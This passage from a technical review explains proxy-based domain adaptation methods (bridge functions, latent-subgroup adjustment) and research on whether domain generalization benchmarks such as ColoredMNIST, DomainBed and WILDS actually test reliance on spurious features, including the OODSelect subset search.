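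The adjustment formula does almost as well as training on target labels, so most of the remaining gap comes from having to infer U. The graph's structure is essential, since the autoencoder without it is no better than ERM. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms covariate and label shift adjustment, which is true for AUROC but not for accuracy. Covariate shift weighting is more accurate, even though it ranks examples worse than chance. This could happen if one label dominates the target data and the model nearly always predicts it.

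The estimator that follows the eigenvalue calculation directly was more fragile. When the proxy was very noisy, it did worse than unadapted ERM, even though its density functions were centred on the true means from the simulation.

### Bridge functions

Tsai and colleagues avoid recovering the subgroups, but they need the proxy in the target too. The proxy makes the example above solvable. Suppose it is positive for 25% of subgroup 1 and 75% of subgroup 2, and subgroup 2 makes up 10% of patients at one source hospital and 30% at another. The proxy is then positive for 30% of patients at the first hospital and 40% at the second, and the illness rates among patients with the symptom are 26% and 38%. The illness rate therefore rises by 1.2 percentage points for each point increase in the proxy rate. In the target, the proxy is positive for 70% of patients, 40 points more than at the first hospital,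 so the predicted illness rate is 26 + 1.2 × 40 = 74%, which is correct.

This calculation amounts to giving patients with the symptom a value of −0.1 if their proxy is negative and 1.1 if it is positive, then averaging. A function m(w, x) that assigns such values is a bridge function. Its values need not be probabilities, but their average must equal the label's average in every source domain e:

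E_e[Y | x] = Σ_w m(w, x) · p_e(w | x).

The bridge carries over to the target if it is correct within each subgroup, meaning that

Σ_w m(w, x) · p(w | u) = E[Y | x, u] for every u.

Neither side depends on how common the subgroups are, so a bridge that is correct for each subgroup is correct for any mix of them. One source domain isn't enough to find it, because many functions match a single average. For example, the illness rate given both the symptom and the proxy fits the first hospital perfectly but predicts only 31% in the target, because the probability that a patient with a positive proxy belongs to a given subgroup depends on how common the subgroups are.

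With concepts, a single source domain can be enough. The bridge is then a function h(w, c), and variation in X replaces the variation between domains used above. The prediction for x in the target is the average of h(W, C) over the target's distribution of W and C given x.

| Method | Needed in the source | Needed in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | X, C, W, Y | X |
| Tsai and colleagues, with concepts | X, C, W, Y | X, C, W |
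| Tsai and colleagues, multi-domain | X, W, Y from several domains | X, W |

The extra target variables are needed only for the sample used in adaptation. The adapted model can then make predictions for new cases from X alone.

Fitting the source averages guarantees a correct bridge within each subgroup only under a condition called completeness. In the concept setting, this means that the only function of U that averages to zero for every combination of x and c is the zero function. Otherwise, the bridge could contain an error that can't be detected from the source data. The multi-domain version requires that, for each x, only the zero function averages to zero in every source domain. If U is discrete, there must be at least as many source domains and proxy values as subgroups, and the domains must differ enough. If U is continuous, no finite number of domains is enough in general. Tsai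 and colleagues construct an error that can't be detected in the first k domains but appears in the next one.

The estimator has two stages, both using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Let φ be the features implied by a kernel, a similarity function like those in HSIC. The first stage predicts the average of φ(W) for given c and x, written μ(c, x). The second stage uses a separate source sample to find the h that minimizes

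(1/2n) Σ_i (y_i − ⟨h, φ(c_i) ⊗ μ(c_i, x_i)⟩)² + λ‖h‖²,

where ⊗ multiplies every feature of the concept by every feature of the proxy and ⟨ , ⟩ is an inner product. Using the average of φ(W) instead of each example's own W keeps the regression from simply learning to predict Y from the proxy. Both stages have exact solutions. A further regression on the target sample then estimates the average features of W and C given x, and their inner product with h is the prediction.

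In the earlier paper's simulation, the concept version's AUROC stayed nearly constant as one subgroup grew from 10% to 90%, while the other methods declined. The earlier eigenvalue method didn't improve when given the target's proxies, so access to those data alone doesn't explain the difference. The next table gives AUROC for the multi-domain version on three tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Subgroup share, sources → target | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | Bridge | Trained on target |
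|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30% → 90% | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.795 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| 40, 50, 60% → 90% | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| 70, 80, 90% → 40% | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.849 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

The bridge leads clearly in the first task, but its lead in the third is no larger than the variation between runs. In addition, IRM and GroupDRO had no target data, so the comparison with them mainly measures how much those data help.

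### Adapting instead of discarding

Another simulation by Tsai and colleagues shows more clearly how this aim differs from TCRI's. The label is roughly X in one subgroup and −X in the other, so X has no stable relation to the label. A method that discards unstable features would have to ignore X and predict zero, with a mean squared error of 1. But if 90% of the target belongs to the first subgroup, predicting 0.8X reduces the error to 0.36. The bridge method, using a proxy that identified the subgroup almost perfectly, came close to the best achievable error.

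An adapted predictor suits only one mix of subgroups. In Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' simulation, the model trained on target labels had an AUROC of 0.919 in the target but only 0.761 in the source, where ordinary ERM had 0.956. Each new domain therefore needs its own sample and adjustment, whereas TCRI is meant to work in unseen domains.

### Finding a good proxy

Tsai and colleagues also ran a small experiment on real chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset. The model predicted whether the radiologist had reported no abnormality. They resampled the images to vary how strongly this label was associated with the patient's sex. Age served as the proxy, and a numerical encoding of the radiologist's report served as the concept. With the reports, adaptation recovered much of the performance of a model trained on target data. But the labels came from these reports, so a hospital that had the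 reports could extract labels and train on those directly.

The multi-domain version, which doesn't use the reports, did no better than kernel models that used only source data. Tsai and colleagues suggest that there were too few source domains, or that they were too similar for such small, noisy samples. The two domains had subgroup shares of 10% and 20%, with 250 training images each. Similar domains magnify errors. In the hospital example, extending the line from proxy rates of 30% and 40% to one of 70% multiplies any error in the second hospital's illness rate by four. Age is also a doubtful proxy, since the method requires W and X to be independent within each subgroup, and age probably affects how a chest X-ray looks.

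A patient's region has a different problem as a proxy, because hospitals in different cities draw patients from different regions whatever their income. The distribution of regions within an income group would therefore change between domains, which the assumptions in both papers rule out. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions usually can't be tested, because U is unobserved, and hope that people will design future datasets to include suitable proxies and concepts.

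An unseen subgroup can cause a large error. Suppose 90% of the target's patients belong to a third subgroup that has the same symptom and proxy rates as subgroup 2, but an illness rate of 20% among those with the symptom. The bridge would predict 74%, when the true rate is 20%. It would make the same error if there were no new subgroup but a new treatment had cut subgroup 2's illness rate from 80% to 20%. In both cases, the error can't be detected from the unlabelled target data, because they look exactly as they would if the method's assumptions held.

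Later work relaxes some of the conditions. In *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025) estimate the causal effect of X on Y in a target where only W is observed. They also allow the domain to affect X directly, as when one hospital's patients are older within every income group. But they prove that the effect generally cannot be identified unless the proxy varies enough across source domains. *Scalable Out-of-distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2024) again estimates the hidden variable's distribution, and acknowledges that its assumptions may fail if that variable is not discrete.

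In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) consider proxies that can't distinguish some subgroups from each other. They group these indistinguishable subgroups together and prove that the target predictor is still identifiable if the source domains mix the resulting groups in sufficiently different ways. They also have to assume that the proxy can detect the differences in outcome that matter. The third subgroup above would violate this assumption.

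Rahiminasab and colleagues also compared Tsai and colleagues' bridge method, using deliberately imperfect proxies, with ordinary training on a few labelled target examples. They used five simulated or partly simulated datasets, with five sizes of shift each. Training on the few labels had the lower error in 14 of the 25 comparisons, including all ten on the two fully simulated datasets. Rahiminasab and colleagues' own method, which chooses which cases to collect proxies for, had a lower error than the bridge method in 23 of the 25, but it also uses some target labels. If a new hospital can label even a few cases, those labels may therefore be more useful than a poor proxy.

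## Whether benchmarks test reliance on spurious features

IRM, TCRI and the adaptation methods all aim to fix a failure of ordinary training (ERM), but on the field's standard tests ERM often does as well as any other method. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built the DomainBed test suite from seven multi-domain datasets. When carefully implemented, ERM reached state-of-the-art accuracy on all seven.

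That result has largely held up. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation, and notes that methods that excel on synthetic tasks still lose a lot of accuracy on WILDS, a later suite of ten real-world datasets that includes satellite images and tissue slides. Scores have risen since 2020, but *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) points out that newer methods start from networks pretrained on web-scale data, so it is unclear whether the methods themselves have improved.

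In 2021, John Miller and colleagues described a second puzzling pattern, known as accuracy on the line. Across many models, those with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted one. If models became more accurate on the training distribution by using spurious features, one would expect some of the most accurate to do badly after a shift. Either spurious features rarely do harm in practice, or the benchmarks lack the shifts that would make them harmful. Salaudeen has argued for the second explanation.

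### Adding a fourth colour domain

The idea appears in an appendix to the 2024 TCRI paper. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth domain to ColoredMNIST in two ways. They trained on three domains and tested on what they call the −90% domain, where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent, with oracle selection.

| Method | Added domain: colour agrees 70% | Added domain: colour agrees 20% |
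|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.3 | 52.6 |
| IRM | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| GroupDRO | 36.4 | 71.4 |
| TCRI | 49.9 | 65.4 |

Salaudeen and Koyejo explain the difference by convex combinations, the mixtures made by pooling the training domains in any proportions. If colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in the training domains, it agrees at least 70% of the time in every mixture. If the third figure is 20%, colour disagrees with the label more often than it agrees in some mixtures, as it does in the test domain. They cite earlier theory that ERM can be sufficient when the test domain is itself such a mixture. Strictly, the −90% domain isn't one even in the second experiment, because colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time there and at least 20% of the time in every mixture.

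ERM trains on only one of these mixtures, the pooled data, which explains its improvement more directly. In the pooled data, colour matches the label in 80% of images in the first experiment and 63% in the second, while the digit's shape matches it in 75% in both. When colour and shape disagree, the best predictor for the pooled data therefore follows colour in the first experiment and shape in the second. ERM's 52.6% accuracy is still barely better than guessing, while GroupDRO, which in effect trains on the hardest mixture, came much closer to the ideal 75%.

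ERM's average accuracy, with each of the four domains held out in turn, hardly changed, from 59.3% in the first experiment to 60.6% in the second, although its accuracy in the −90% domain more than tripled.

Salaudeen and Koyejo concede that it is hard to tell which kind a given benchmark is. The main sign they found of the easier kind is similar scores for ERM and the specialised methods. But similar scores can also mean that every method has failed, as ERM, IRM and GroupDRO all did in the original ColoredMNIST's −90% domain under the usual selection rule.

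### When a shift can expose a shortcut

In a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo proposed a more precise criterion. A shift is a reliable test if the non-causal correlations in the training data reverse, or if their signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues developed this criterion into a theory and audited existing datasets in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in 2025.

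Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) calls a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in its training data generalizes well to the shifted data. On a well-specified benchmark, using the spurious correlations lowers accuracy, so the test can distinguish models that rely on them from models that don't.

ColoredMNIST shows where the boundary between well-specified and misspecified test domains lies. In the first two domains, predicting from colour is 85% accurate and predicting from shape is 75% accurate. If colour agrees with the label a fraction p of the time in the test domain, the colour rule's accuracy there is p and the shape rule's is still 0.75. A test domain with p = 0.8 is therefore misspecified, because the colour rule is still more accurate. One with p = 0.1 is well-specified because the correlation reverses. One with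 p = 0.6 is also well-specified, because colour still agrees with the label more often than not but less often than shape does. The test domain is therefore well-specified only if colour's agreement with the label falls by more than 10 percentage points, which was the colour rule's original advantage.

The same example shows why accuracy on the line should disappear. Suppose a model follows colour in a fraction t of the cases where colour and shape disagree, and shape in the rest. Its accuracies are

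training distribution: 0.75 + 0.10·t
test domain: 0.75 + (p − 0.75)·t.

As t increases, training accuracy rises. Test accuracy also rises if p is above 0.75, but falls if p is below 0.75. The condition that makes the benchmark well-specified also makes the slope of the line relating test accuracy to training accuracy negative.

The formal definition of accuracy on the line requires some number a and a small tolerance ε such that

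|Φ⁻¹(training accuracy of f) − a·Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy of f)| ≤ ε for every model f.

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 85% becomes 1.04. With p = 0.8, a = 1.13 fits both the shape rule and the colour rule to within 0.09. With p = 0.1, the colour rule's shifted accuracy converts to −1.28, and no positive a brings the colour rule's error below 1.04.

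Accuracy on the line is good evidence of misspecification only if the models differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature. If all the models in a study rely on colour to the same degree and differ only in how well they recognise digits, the models that recognise digits better will do better in both domains. Accuracy in the two domains will then be positively correlated even though the shift is well-specified.

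In a March 2025 talk with the same title as the TMLR paper, Salaudeen (2025) described the conditions for a reliable test as sufficient and in some cases necessary. The version published in August calls them necessary and sufficient. Under either version, a well-specified shift rules out accuracy on the line, meaning a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but a shift without that correlation isn't necessarily well-specified. For example, a test set with random labels would show no correlation, but it wouldn't test whether models rely on spurious features.

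### The audit

Salaudeen and colleagues applied their criterion to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most show accuracy on the line. A later paper by Salaudeen and other co-authors gives correlations for some of the usual splits: 0.89 for Terra Incognita with camera site L46 as the test domain, 0.86 for chest X-rays from a new hospital system, and 0.81 for PACS with sketches as the test domain. None of these splits would be a good test of reliance on spurious features by the TMLR criterion. The original ColoredMNIST meets the criterion by construction when its −90% domain is the test domain.

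Few datasets are well-specified. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest finding more by looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change many correlations at once.

One objection is that a correlation that still helps in new domains isn't spurious. If real hospitals or camera sites rarely reverse it, a model that uses it will be more accurate, and ERM's good scores are justified. This seems right if the goal is average accuracy in domains like those in the benchmark. But high average accuracy doesn't help someone who needs a model to work where the correlation fails. If researchers use only benchmarks on which ERM fails, they can learn which method works best under a harmful shift, but not how often such shifts occur.

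### Failures hidden by the average

After his doctorate, Salaudeen joined Marzyeh Ghassemi's laboratory at MIT, where he looked for harmful correlations in benchmarks that appear safe. In the NeurIPS paper *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can come from combining very different examples. For example, if colour agrees with the label in 80% of test images, models that follow colour do well overall but get the other 20% wrong.

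Their method, OODSelect, searches for such a subset without knowing what the shortcut is. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same domains and record which shifted examples each model classifies correctly. They then choose S examples so that the correlation across models between training-distribution accuracy and accuracy on those examples is as low as possible. Since trying every subset is infeasible, they give each example a weight between 0 and 1 and minimize

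correlation + λ·(S − sum of the weights)²

by gradient descent. The second term keeps the total close to S. The table shows the largest subset they report for each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest subset | Share | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
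| Camelyon (tumour slides), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

A search over this many examples could find a negative correlation by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues choose the subset with one group of models and measure the correlation on another. The correlation is still negative, but weaker, when the two groups use different architectures. Rank correlations show the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on a few outlying models. Separate searches for subsets of different sizes also select many of the same examples.

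Neither the difficulty of the examples in the subsets nor their distance from the training data explains the result. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that models misclassified most often had a correlation near zero. The ten PACS images farthest from the training images, as measured by a pretrained vision-language model, still had a correlation of 0.52.

These controls make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't fully rule out wrong labels. If a healthy X-ray is labelled as diseased, accurate models will disagree with the label more often than poor ones, so the search will tend to select it. The most-misclassified examples may include both wrongly labelled images and hard ones. Better models get the wrongly labelled images "wrong" more often and the hard ones wrong less often, so the two trends could cancel out.

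The sizes of the subsets and correlations also need careful interpretation. If every model reads 90 of 100 X-rays correctly, and models with higher training accuracy do worse on the other 10, then accuracy on all 100 falls as training accuracy rises, even though only 10 images are responsible. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Ghassemi as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. That may be true of a subset's overall accuracy, but it doesn't mean the model fails on most images in the subset. At a correlation of −0.3, training accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variation between models. The X-ray correlation is stronger, at −0.60 for the 55,000 images.

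The images selected for the Terra Incognita subset include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones look more like the training data, with bobcats centred in daylight. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients have a label for less common conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% in the full set, while the share with no finding is almost the same. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with these conditions and on those with an enlarged central chest area. However, the shift in patient mix is modest and doesn't show which image features misled the models.

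It would be useful to run OODSelect on held-out data from the training domains too. In ColoredMNIST's first two domains, 15% of images have the misleading colour, so the search should find a negatively correlated subset even without a shift. Comparing the two searches would show how much of the problem comes from the new domain and how much was already present in the training domains.

### Other explanations for ERM's success

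In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) focus on the training domains rather than the test domain. They argue that ERM approaches the stable predictor when its training domains differ enough. When they reduced how often colour agrees with the label in ColoredMNIST's second training domain from 80% to 50%, ERM's accuracy in the −90% domain rose from 28.3% to 49.5%.

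This change also lowered colour's average agreement from 85% to 70%, below the 75% that shape achieves, so the improvement may come from a weaker shortcut rather than greater variety. Their regression experiment has the same problem, because the more varied domains also have much noisier spurious features on average. Their main theorem does not settle whether variety helps, because it assumes only an upper limit on how much the domains differ, which identical domains also satisfy. A better experiment would compare training domains at 90% and 50% with two domains at 70%. If variety matters, ERM should do better with the first pair.

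ERM also relied on colour, even after training on the more varied pair. When Zheng and Teng swapped the colours in test images from the first domain, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 43.6%.

Zhou and colleagues' hardness result shows that stable features can be identifiable but impractical to find, which they offer as a possible reason why specialised methods fail to beat ERM. They suggest that the subtle, high-dimensional shifts in DomainBed-style data may lack the structure that makes the search tractable. The amount of data also matters. In their version of ColoredMNIST, a model trained on grey images scored 10 points higher than IRM and 13 higher than ERM with 500 training images, but only 2 and 3 points higher with 2,000. They caution that this gap doesn't prove that the computation is hard, because removing colour changes the input. The explanation also does little to explain why ERM's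 own accuracy holds up after a shift.

One could distinguish these explanations by training a second model on data with a suspected shortcut removed, such as camera-trap pictures with the background cut out. If the benchmark is misspecified, the second model should do no better than ERM in the test domain and may do worse. If training on varied domains has made ERM rely little on the shortcut, the two models should do about equally well, and changing the background in test images should hardly affect ERM's predictions. If stable features are present but hard to learn, the second model should do clearly better than ERM, by a margin that shrinks with more data. Different explanations may be right for different datasets.

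### From chest tubes to language models

The safety argument is clearest in medicine. Koyejo told Stanford HAI about a 2019 study of a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tube can miss the patients who still need treatment.

An ordinary benchmark could easily fail to reveal this. Suppose 80% of the collapsed lungs in two hospitals' archives show a tube and no healthy lungs do. A model that only detects tubes would find 80% of cases at both hospitals, so its performance would appear to transfer perfectly, but it would miss every untreated collapsed lung. A well-specified test would use X-rays taken before treatment.

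Salaudeen and colleagues recommend prioritizing benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoiding averages across datasets, and using evaluations that reflect the intended use to select models. The last recommendation is the most important, because a hospital that knows it needs to diagnose untreated patients can test for that directly. The OODSelect paper also recommends that developers report results on large negatively correlated subsets and try to improve both these results and the average.

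The subsets depend on the models used to select them, which limits their use as permanent tests. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on the benchmark, the correlations on the selected images were positive again, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon. They don't take this as evidence of robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their pretraining data.

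The evidence on text also comes from classifiers. The task in Civil Comments is to classify comments as toxic or not, and the models in the OODSelect experiments ranged from BERT to GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Stanford HAI's article extends the concern to foundation models and large language models, and Koyejo includes generative models in general. Extending it is reasonable, but these experiments don't test whether the concern applies to those models. To test that, researchers would need to identify a cue that a language model might rely on, then find or build realistic tasks in which following the cue gives the wrong answer.
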